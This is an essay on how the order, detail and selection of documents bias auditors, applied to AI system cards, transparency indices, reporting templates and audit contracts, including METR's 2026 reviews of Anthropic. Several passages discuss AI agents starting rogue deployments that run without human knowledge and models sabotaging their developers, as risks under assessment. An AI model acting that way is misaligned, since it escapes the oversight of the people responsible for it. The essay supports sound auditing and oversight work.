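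Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, asked auditors from a Big 4 firm in Germany how likely a struggling company was to stay in business for another year. In their first experiment, 161 auditors with an average of 11 years' experience made an initial estimate, then revised it after each of four further facts. Those who read the two encouraging facts last raised their average estimate from 55.0% to 63.4%. Those who read the two discouraging facts last lowered theirs from 52.7% to 48.7%. The order of the facts therefore shifted the average revision by 12.4 percentage points.

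These results are compatible with the code review experiment, in which people did worst on the last file. The programmers in that experiment had to spot a problem that nobody had pointed out, and they spent less time on the last file. In the recency experiments, the researchers had already picked out the important facts and presented them one by one, so only the weight people gave each fact varied. A developer could exploit both effects by putting an awkward result deep in an appendix and ending the report with a reassuring conclusion.

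### Experience and accountability

Some auditors seem less vulnerable to recency. Kennedy's dissertation *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, which won an award in 1993, tested whether people judge evidence more evenly when they have to justify their conclusions to someone else. MBA students showed a recency effect, which disappeared when Kennedy made them accountable. Professional auditors showed none to begin with. Kennedy suggested that they had carried over habits from their job, where they constantly have to justify their judgements.

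Kennedy's auditors may also have had an easier task. According to Koch and colleagues, Kennedy used eight pieces of evidence averaging about 13 words each and regarded the task as simple for auditors but complex for students. The items in Koch and colleagues' first experiment averaged 48 words. This difference in length may be one reason order affected experienced auditors in their study but not in Kennedy's. Documents about AI systems are much longer than the items in either study.

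Accountability did not help students or auditors overcome another bias Kennedy tested, the curse of knowledge, in which people struggle to ignore what they know when judging how things would look without it. Kennedy argues that accountability makes people try harder, which helps only when a bias comes from lack of effort. An auditor who has seen the client's figure cannot easily forget it, so accountability may do little to prevent anchoring either.

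The evidence on experience is mixed. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found that more experienced auditors showed less recency. They found only weak support for their prediction that experience would also matter when an auditor reviewed a subordinate's recency-biased judgement. Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts, in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, studied tax professionals and found that order affected only the experienced ones, and the client's preferences affected only the inexperienced ones.

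Sceptical auditors seem somewhat less prone to recency. Koch and colleagues gave their auditors a questionnaire on professional scepticism. In the first experiment, the overall score made no significant difference to recency, but auditors who scored high on the questions about examining evidence showed somewhat less recency. In the second, 92 auditors read eight longer facts and gave one opinion at the end. The more sceptical auditors put in more effort, and those who put in more effort showed less recency.

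A simple routine may counter order effects more dependably than an auditor's temperament does. In *Eliminating recency with self-review*, Ashton and Kennedy (2002) found that staff auditors judging whether a company would survive gave more weight to the evidence they saw last, and that having them review their own work eliminated this bias. AI auditors could apply this by listing the evidence for and against a conclusion, then rereading the list in reverse order before deciding.

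### Splitting a figure into parts

There is less evidence about detail than about order. In *Financial statement disaggregation decisions and auditors' tolerance for misstatement*, Libby and Brown (2013) found that experienced auditors required a company to correct smaller errors in its income statement when the company had split its figures into finer categories.

In a hypothetical example, a company reports operating costs of $100 million on one line, and its auditor ignores errors below 5%. The auditor would ignore a $4 million error, which is 4% of that line. If the company splits the costs into ten lines of $10 million each and the whole error falls on one of them, that line is wrong by 40%, well above the auditor's threshold.

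The effect was much weaker when the finer figures appeared in the notes to the accounts rather than in the main statement. Prominence therefore mattered as well as detail, even though the auditors knew about the error in both cases. The auditors disagreed about whether to judge an error against the finer figures and about what the guidance required. They expected the US securities regulator to examine uncorrected errors in those figures more closely, which may have made them stricter.

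Libby and Brown's experiment concerns what auditors do about a known error, so it cannot show whether more detailed figures make them more likely to notice one. It does give developers a reason to report totals instead of breakdowns. An auditor might accept a 97% refusal rate across all languages but demand changes after seeing 60% for Swahili in the main table. Based on Libby and Brown's results, the auditor would probably be less likely to demand changes if the same 60% were in an appendix.

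Documents can also help people notice problems. A datasheet is a standard set of questions about a dataset, such as how its makers collected the data and whom it describes. The title of Karen Boyd's 2021 study, cited in *Right the docs* (2023), is its conclusion: *Datasheets for datasets help ML engineers notice and understand ethical issues in training data*. But a dataset's makers usually answer the questions themselves, and engineers choosing data for a model have a different job from auditors checking a company's claims.

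### From these experiments to AI audits

None of these experiments involved people auditing an AI developer. A direct test would give two groups of AI auditors the same records and the same time, but each a different summary or index, and count how many planted problems each group found. It would also need a group with no summary, since a biased summary might still be more useful than none.

When auditors use an AI model to analyze documents, its answers can also depend on the order in which it receives them, even though a model does not get bored as a human reviewer can. The experiments on people don't show how large this effect is for any particular model.

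An auditor using a tool, however, can easily run the test. Suppose the auditor shuffles 40 documents ten times and asks the tool to list possible problems each time. If it flags a discrepancy in nine of the ten runs, order probably makes little difference to that finding. If it flags another in only two, a single run would probably have missed it. The auditor should look into both, because a problem can be real even if the tool rarely flags it.

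Shuffling does not remove the influence of the developer's summary, because the summary is in the file every time. The auditor can check for this influence by running the tool on the underlying records alone and comparing the results. Human auditors cannot do the same with their own reading, because they cannot forget a summary they have read.

### The Nimrod safety case

Official accident inquiries show how documents affect reviewers in real cases, though the documents' effect is harder to separate from everything else that went wrong. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined why nobody had dealt with the danger beforehand.

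The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked on the Nimrod fleet's safety case, which should have identified any hazard capable of destroying an aircraft. The customer, a project team at the Ministry of Defence, carried out the last phase of the work. The technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser, a role similar to an auditor's.

According to the Review's executive summary, BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from a hot air duct close to the fuel system, was in both groups. Many of the open hazards came with only a vague recommendation for further work.

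At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the impression that it had finished the job properly and that they could sign it off. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained, and that this lulled them into a false sense of security. One sentence giving the two percentages would have made it much harder to treat the work as complete.

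But the reviewers could have done more to protect themselves. The ministry's team did not read BAE Systems' reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of the reports. Nearly everyone assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

The misleading handover explains only part of what followed. The ministry's team later assessed the outstanding hazards itself and classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. The team had noticed the hazard by then but misjudged it. An honest handover might have prompted more careful work, but it would not have given the team the expertise or attention it lacked.

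Other causes had little to do with documentation. The design flaws dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Budget cuts and reorganisations had distracted the ministry from safety, and delays to a replacement aircraft had kept XV230 in service. Haddon-Cave still concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident.

### The flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Investigators focused on the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight-control computer that could push the nose down automatically. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked an international panel to examine how it had certified the aircraft.

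The Joint Authorities Technical Review had 28 members and a chairman, Christopher Hart, a former head of the US National Transportation Safety Board. It spent two weeks going through Boeing's certification documents and published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019).

Boeing had certified the MAX as a modified version of an aircraft first approved in 1967. In such cases, American rules require the manufacturer to assess only the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect. The panel concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed this procedure for the flight controls, and that it worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects or how systems interacted. Reviewers could therefore approve each change without anyone examining the combined result.

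Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then adapted it for low speeds during development, which made a fairly benign function much more aggressive. According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, nobody evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function during certification. An AI developer could create a similar problem by describing each new tool, filter or permission in a separate document. Every document might be accurate, but an auditor would have to combine them to learn what the system could now do.

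The panel also concluded that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about the system, according to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019). In his covering letter, Hart said only that poor communication might have been partly responsible for the failure to deal with the new version's risks.

Better documents would not have fixed several other problems. MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was a design flaw. Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) describes the panel's concern that some of them had faced "undue pressures". The guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and respond to a failure was also out of date.

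Some of these problems probably made the poor communication more harmful. With more specialists and a larger role in the work, the FAA would have been more likely to ask about what Boeing had left out. The panel recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, which would require someone to put the separate pieces together before approving any of them.

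## What published system cards report and leave out

AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to put in a system card, whereas regulators tell aircraft manufacturers which documents to submit. Several research groups have measured what AI developers choose to include.

System cards grew out of model cards, short standard summaries of a trained model that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews the early research on model cards, which found that developers wrote mostly about the model's design, training data and intended use, and much less about its limitations or how they had tested it.

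### Scores for transparency and safety

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the energy used in training to protection for whistleblowers. The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

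Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. Most published test results, but often didn't describe the method in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell whether a model worked out an answer or repeated one from its training data.

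Some of the fall since 2024 may be due to changes in the index, because the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 and withheld both in 2025.

Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) describes an index that scores 13 companies on transparency. Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled the other six from public information. The three highest-scoring companies all wrote their own reports, while the three lowest all left the task to the researchers. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts in.

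The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades what companies do about safety, but much of its evidence comes from the companies' own documents. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gave seven experts a file of evidence on each of nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The experts graded each area using their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. In July, Anthropic came top with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with a C each. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, which includes testing for dangerous abilities, and no other company got better than a D+.

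Five companies also answered a questionnaire. The four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) ranked in the bottom four. Not answering may have given the experts less to credit, or companies that neglect safety may also be less likely to answer questionnaires.

For *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used a program to search the web for documentation on 50 models. Three language models then voted on whether the developer had covered each topic in detail, merely mentioned it or left it out. Each topic was worth up to four points per model, or 200 points across all 50. The largest gaps were in deception, hallucination and child safety, where developers lost 148 (74%), 124 (62%) and 116 (58%) of the available points.

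The weights partly determine which gaps look largest. Refusals were worth only one point per model, so the 50 models together could lose at most 50 points on them.

Mamirov and colleagues place xAI among the best-documented developers, with about 80% of the available points. In the same month, Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, and seven months later the Future of Life Institute gave it an F. The three groups did not all examine the same models, and they also used different criteria. Only five of Wan and colleagues' 100 indicators are categorized as risks, whereas Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of their points to critical risks and safety evaluations. An auditor who used one of these rankings to decide where to look would have followed the index's priorities instead of the developer's.

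None of Wan and colleagues' indicators concerns where in a document the information appears, so a company can put an awkward disclosure in an appendix without doing worse on them. Section titles can also make information hard to find. In 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section titles. Usage information alone appeared under 97 of them. Over 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, but only about 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially.

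### Missing details about the tests

A published test result is hard to interpret without knowing who ran the test and under what conditions. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) looked for nine kinds of context in 20 reports on evaluations of frontier models, some by developers and some by outside testers. They gave each report two points for each kind it covered comprehensively, one for each it covered minimally and none for each it left out.

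The average score was 0.86. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30) and on what the testers had evaluated (1.25). They scored much lower on the testers' access and resources (0.35), and lowest on how the company had chosen and paid them (0.15). Only three of the 20 gave the testers' backgrounds. These gaps matter because a tester who had a week with a heavily filtered model would probably find less than one who had two months without the filters. A reader who sees only that the testers found nothing serious can't tell which kind of access they had.

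Reports from a single company also varied, with four Google DeepMind documents averaging between 0.56 and 1.44. The newest report in the sample dates from February 2025, so the averages may not describe today's system cards.

Test methods can change between the original paper and the system card. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test of laboratory knowledge. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) accepts that such changes can make a test more useful, but points out that outsiders can't follow them unless the developer documents them well. It also describes reports that compare a model with the "human average" without defining how expert the humans were, and reports that give results only for a model with its safeguards switched on. With safeguards on, a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge could mean that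 the model lacks the knowledge or that it declined to share it.

System cards sometimes leave out items that only the developer has. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) lists five main types of safety claim and what a reader would need to check each one. For one type, these include the reward model, which scores a model's answers during training, and the programs that ran the evaluation. Developers almost never release either.

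### Which version of the model the results describe

Developers often change a model's instructions, filters or weights after publishing its system card, so readers need to know which snapshot, or fixed version, the developer tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to models through an API, which lets other programs use them. Seven published numerical safety results, but only Anthropic named the exact snapshot it had tested. None gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model described in the safety report.

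A model's name doesn't reliably identify its version. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months through ten documented releases. Companies also tend to document launches and price changes in much more detail than changes in the behaviour of models already in use.

One person did all the scoring and a co-author then checked the supporting evidence, so another team might score some borderline cases differently. Abraham and Bucknall's descriptions of OpenAI's GPT-5 card and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 card show how two developers can treat the same question. Both companies have since released newer models.

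| | GPT-5 card | Claude Opus 4.7 card |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 40 pages | Over 200 pages |
| Breakdown of safety results | By category and by model variant | Includes comparisons with earlier Opus models |
| Model tested | "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", names that can cover several versions | The final released snapshot |
| Results from other versions | Unclear, because the card names no snapshot | Some scores for dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards |

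A reader of the GPT-5 card could ask why the model did worse in one category than in another, or why two variants differed, but could not tell from the card which snapshot of the model produced the scores. OpenAI's API offers dated snapshots, such as the one from 7 August 2025. If an outsider tested that snapshot and got a worse result, OpenAI could reply that the card described a different one, and the outsider could not use the card to check.

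A reader of the Opus 4.7 card could test the named snapshot and compare the results directly. The check would be imperfect, because Anthropic could serve the same weights with different instructions or filters. The terms of service may also hinder such testing. Both companies restrict the use of their models to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

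Anthropic's use of the highest score is cautious, since the danger is that a model can do too much. But readers don't learn how the released model scored, and model generations are harder to compare. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally capable, and the scores of their snapshots vary randomly with a standard deviation of three points. If the developer tests three snapshots of the old model and ten of the new one, the new model's highest score will be about two points higher on average, which a reader might mistake for progress.

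Abraham and Bucknall's questions about safety evaluations do not cover sample sizes, failed tests or where a result appears in the card, so an auditor would need to check these separately. For example, a refusal rate of 97% has a margin of error of about one percentage point for 1,000 requests but about five for 50. A dangerous ability could also look weaker than it is if the developer counted several crashed test attempts as failures by the model.

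### Templates for reporting

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to get developers to report such details, in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For each test, developers should report the number of questions, an example with its answer, the exact model version, the safeguards in place, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

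Each criterion has a minimum standard, worth half a point, and a full standard. To meet the minimum for the number of questions, a developer has to state how many it gave the model. If these came from a longer test, full credit also requires the developer to state the length of the original and explain how it picked the subset. That would make it harder for a developer to drop difficult questions unnoticed.

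STREAM also partly restricts where information appears. Everything has to be in one document, and most details in the summary of the test they concern, so a developer gets no credit for putting a caveat in a separate paper. But the developer can still put its best result at the start of the chapter and its worst at the end.

STREAM is weaker on selection because it applies only to tests that the developer reports. It also lets the developer largely decide how to break down a result. In the invented case from the first section, a model refused 97% of harmful requests overall but only 60% in Swahili. The developer could state the sample size, model version and margin of error and still give only the overall figure. STREAM's checklist includes results under alternative test conditions, which might prompt a careful developer to separate the languages, but no item requires a breakdown by language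 or any other group.

Staufer and colleagues propose audit cards, a template that mostly lists topics to report: who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. The template also covers the justifications, assumptions and limitations behind the audit. A developer can add this information to an existing system card instead of publishing a separate audit card. Knowing who paid for a test might affect how hard a reader looks for the Swahili failures, but the reader still would not know where to look.

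Developers also use models internally, sometimes before the public hears of them. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues propose 15 questions about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or generating training data. Several questions specify the form of the answer. For example, companies would report what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to these models, averaged over the month before publication, and whether the models typically work without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Companies could answer other questions, such as which uses they prohibit, with anything from one sentence to a full policy.

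Where details would reveal trade secrets or help attackers, Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only high-level or redacted summaries and giving the rest to regulators and trusted outsiders. An auditor should therefore ask for the detailed answers as well as the published ones.

| Template or duty | Level of detail | Order | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Fixed for methods and overall scores, but not for breakdowns by group | Keeps details with the relevant test, but leaves the sequence open | Covers only tests that the developer reports |
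| Audit cards | Mostly left to the author | Left to the author | Names nine kinds of context |
| Charnock and colleagues' list | Fixed for some answers | Left to the author | Names 15 questions about internal use |
| EU Code and SB 53, on internal use | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Name broad subjects |

### Legal duties to report

Legislators have been less specific than the researchers. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to describe in their model reports how they have used a model and expect to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries of the assessments. Neither specifies what information about internal use developers must disclose or make public.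 New York's RAISE Act also requires private reports to regulators.

A developer could meet the EU requirement with the sentence "We use the model for coding, research and evaluation," or with a table showing how often the model works unsupervised on each of these tasks. The sentence would cover the required topic but give an auditor little to question.

Current rules are also vague about when developers must update their reports. Abraham and Bucknall find that the rules often require an update after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either term. The European Commission gives a rough threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to further training. A developer could rewrite a model's hidden instructions or replace a safety filter without approaching that threshold. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers should have to disclose any change to such a component,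 and that a large enough change in refusals or dangerous abilities should require new tests.

In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney proposes a single standard for reports on internal use under all three regimes. Frontier companies run their most capable models internally for weeks before releasing them, so a system card published on release day comes too late to warn anyone about that period.

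Much of this reporting is private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that laws and voluntary commitments increasingly direct information to recipients privately, and argues that this can't replace public transparency. The report's researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports for 13 organisations, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). Auditors may benefit if they can see the private reports, but outsiders won't be able to check them for mistakes.

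### When the template becomes the agenda

Templates can misdirect attention too. An auditor who has worked through all 28 STREAM criteria may feel that the audit is complete, and a developer who knows the criteria has good reason to concentrate on them. Abraham and Bucknall raise a similar problem with their own proposal, since companies might keep a model behaving well on the official test questions while its other behaviour changes.

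Changes in transparency index scores suggest that companies respond to the index's questions. The 100 indicators stayed the same between 2023 and 2024, but the researchers began asking companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Some of the new information was valuable, such as how much computing power went into training, while some was easy to provide, such as several companies' clarification that they used no human labour to create training data. In 2025 the researchers changed many of the questions, and the average fell to 41. The companies and methods also changed, so the drop is only weak evidence that companies had been preparing for the old questions.

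A developer can also score well despite serious obstacles to checking its work. Cohere, whose terms of service prohibit benchmarking, got the highest percentage on Abraham and Bucknall's scorecard, just ahead of OpenAI. On Staufer and colleagues' scale, a report gets full marks for review if it says that nobody reviewed the work and justifies this. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report can meet their standard even if the underlying test is badly flawed. Such a report should give readers enough information to see the flaws, but they still have to look for them.

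McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent box-ticking by asking narrow questions. They ask about the experience of the people who wrote the test questions and whether anyone independently checked the answers, rather than whether a report describes how the developer made the test. They also had five people score two reports using a draft of the questions, then clarified the wording based on their feedback. A developer would find it harder to satisfy such questions with a vague paragraph, though it could still lie.

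Without a template, the developer alone decides what the report covers, and readers may not notice what is missing. If a template includes a question about whether the developer ran a particular test, the developer has to answer yes or no, or leave a visible blank. An auditor can infer more from that blank than from an omission in a free-form report. Templates also help people who are short of time, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers sometimes test models under severe time pressure before release.

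No list will include every test that matters. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the official questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they expect this only to reduce the problem. An auditor can also write down their own concerns before reading a completed template and add a final open question: "Which tests did you run that this form does not ask about?" In the invented case, the developer would then have to either disclose the longer conversations it had left out of the file or lie about them.

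## Agreeing terms that limit the developer's control

A reporting template has the same questions for every developer, but an auditor can ask for much more in a contract, such as the right to publish the findings and to choose which systems to examine. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers usually grant access to nonpublic information through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessments. Auditors can negotiate these points more easily before the work begins, because walking away is much harder after several weeks on site.

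The evaluator METR has published the terms of several of its 2026 engagements, so outsiders can compare what it agreed to with what it reported.

### Setting the scope

In the simplest arrangement, the developer names the claims it wants someone to check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) took this approach for METR, relying solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such a review takes fairly little work, and both sides can tell when it is finished. But the developer has already decided which risks the document covers and how to divide them up.

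A careful reviewer can still find gaps. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* assessed eight ways Anthropic thought its Claude Opus 4.6 model might contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR objected that Anthropic's argument also needed to state the assumption that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. Anthropic's 2025 report had included this assumption, so METR had an earlier version for comparison. An auditor should ask for previous versions of any document under review.

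The auditor can also choose the question. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR asked whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. Each company answered questions and gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time, including their raw written reasoning. METR tied the work to a four-week window instead of a product launch, which left the companies less room to choose which models METR saw.

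Cotra (2026) works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* in a personal capacity. She argues that developers' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to verify, and that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore thinks outside investigators should form their own hypotheses and gather evidence on them, as scientists do. However, an open-ended investigation is harder to budget for and harder for the developer's staff to prepare for.

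Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard process in which auditors can choose their own measures and adjust the scope as issues emerge. A contract can allow for this by reserving some of the auditors' time. In a 600-hour audit, the parties might plan 480 hours in advance and leave 120 for whatever the auditors find. Without a reserve, an auditor who discovers an unlisted internal tool may need the developer's permission to examine it.

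### A full inventory to choose from

The right to choose what to examine is of little use if the auditor doesn't know what exists. The agreement should therefore entitle the auditor to a list of every model, internal use and test within the scope, including tests the developer abandoned, before anyone makes a selection.

A developer can write this list for the audit, or export it from a system it already uses, such as the record of jobs run on its computers. A list written for the audit is easier to read, but its author can merge awkward items or forget them. An export may be full of meaningless file names, but the people who created its entries were probably not thinking about an auditor. It makes sense to ask for both, with each item on the readable list linked to its entries in the export.

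Financial auditors have dealt with company-produced lists for decades. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. Under its standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, an auditor who relies on information from the company must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that it is. The auditor must also evaluate whether the information is precise and detailed enough for the audit. The international standard, ISA 500, is similar but gives the auditor more discretion to decide how much checking the circumstances require.

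These standards cover both selection and granularity. In the invented case, the 97% refusal rate is not detailed enough for an auditor who wants to know whether the safeguards work in every language, so an auditor following AS 1105 would have to ask for more. The auditor would also have to check whether the 1,000 requests were the only ones.

AI auditors have less outside evidence than financial auditors for checking the lists they are given. Financial auditors can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements and its customers' records, but no outside party keeps a record of a developer's safety tests. The contract can partly make up for this by requiring the developer to keep all its test records, including those of failed runs, from the day it signs.

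### The order of work

Most developers will offer to start with a presentation, which is often sensible because an engineer can explain in an hour what an outsider might take days to work out. But the gross profit experiment described earlier suggests that auditors who see the client's answer first may find it harder to recognise an error.

The agreement can give the auditors time before the presentation. They might spend the first two days reading only the inventory and a technical description of the system, and use these to choose their first 20 records. They would then go into the presentation with their own questions. A larger team could instead send half its members to the presentation while the others start on the records.

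Under Rule 34 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party to a lawsuit must normally produce requested documents as it keeps them in the usual course of business, or organise and label them to match the categories in the request. The rule makers added this requirement in 1980, after an American Bar Association committee reported that some parties deliberately mixed critical documents with others to hide their significance.

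The party producing the documents usually chooses between the two arrangements. An audit contract could give this choice to the auditor, or require the original folders plus an index organized by the auditor's questions. The original folders show which records the staff kept together, and the index saves time.

Rule 34 also lets the requesting party specify the form of electronic records. For an AI audit, that could mean searchable logs instead of screenshots, so the auditor can sort the entries in any order.

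Late delivery can also determine what an auditor examines. If the most important logs arrive two days before the deadline, the auditor will probably have spent most of the budget on the records that came earlier. A simple remedy is to extend the deadline by one day for each day a priority record is late.

### When the developer refuses

Developers will refuse some requests, often with good reason, such as when a log contains customers' private messages. But if the developer can refuse without leaving a record, readers of the final report will not know that the auditor asked.

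Rule 34 also requires a party that objects to a request to give specific grounds and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. In an audit, the two sides could similarly keep a shared list of refused requests, with the date, the reason, any substitute the developer offered and the effect on the auditor's conclusions. As substitutes, Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team view the material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or using an AI system to analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

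In a voluntary audit, the auditor usually has nobody to appeal to if the developer withholds records, unlike a party to a lawsuit, who can ask a judge to overrule an objection. The consequences therefore have to come through the report. American financial auditors should ordinarily decline to give any opinion on a client's accounts if the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the scope of the audit. An AI auditor could similarly agree in advance which records are essential to each conclusion, and publish "no conclusion" if the developer withholds them.

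A developer can refuse most completely by withdrawing from the process. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR let each company withdraw silently at any point before the company approved the release of its nonpublic information. This probably made it easier to recruit four rivals for a process with no established template. But silent withdrawals can make an industry look safer than it is. If eight companies joined such an exercise and the three with the weakest monitoring left, the public would read about five companies with fairly good monitoring and never learn about the other three.

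Naming the participants at the start would prevent this. During the review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that the review was under way. If the review had never appeared, outsiders could at least have asked why.

### Redactions and vetoes

The developer may want to check a draft for mistakes, remove secrets or stop publication, and the agreement should treat these as separate rights. The case for letting the developer comment is strong because auditors make mistakes, and Brundage and colleagues recommend giving companies a structured opportunity to correct factual errors. There is also a good case for letting it redact material that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. A veto on publication is much harder to justify, except perhaps to persuade a nervous company to try a first audit.

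METR accepted a general veto over its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. It explained that it was still piloting the process and aimed to limit companies to redactions in future. Anthropic still held a veto over the review by Jurkovic and colleagues in October, because METR had agreed to that work under older terms.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

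METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November under newer terms, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

| METR's work in 2026 | What the companies could do | What they removed |
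|---|---|---|
| Review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Veto or redact | Details in one minor point, which METR reworded |
| Frontier Risk Report | Leave silently, or redact or anonymise their own nonpublic information | An unstated number of details that METR did not consider highly relevant, plus any that the report notes |
| October review by Jurkovic and colleagues | Veto or redact | Nothing |
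| November assessment of research speed | Redact nonpublic information | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |

Anthropic had the least formal power over METR's report but removed the most from it, probably because METR had seen much more. The October reviewers had read only a risk report, which contained little for Anthropic to redact from their review. If a report has no redactions, the auditor may not have had access to anything secret.

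A developer's veto can also affect a report without being used, because an auditor may soften a sentence before the developer sees it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they did not change any of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. That is reassuring about the review itself, but it doesn't show whether the prospect of review influenced the first draft.

Anthropic said its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, and it added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot judge whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

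Small differences in wording can matter when readers cannot see the evidence. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are accurate, but a reader of the public version could easily have pictured a much lower number.

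Auditors also need a way to judge individual redactions. METR used four tests for the sabotage report:

- how much the developer redacted, and what kind of material it was
- whether METR agreed with the developer's stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the developer's interests and the public's
- whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report

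Anthropic had redacted five passages, four of them to protect intellectual property. METR found that one of the four contained commercially sensitive information but no intellectual property, and that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside. Overall, METR thought publishing the five passages would not have significantly improved public understanding of the risk.

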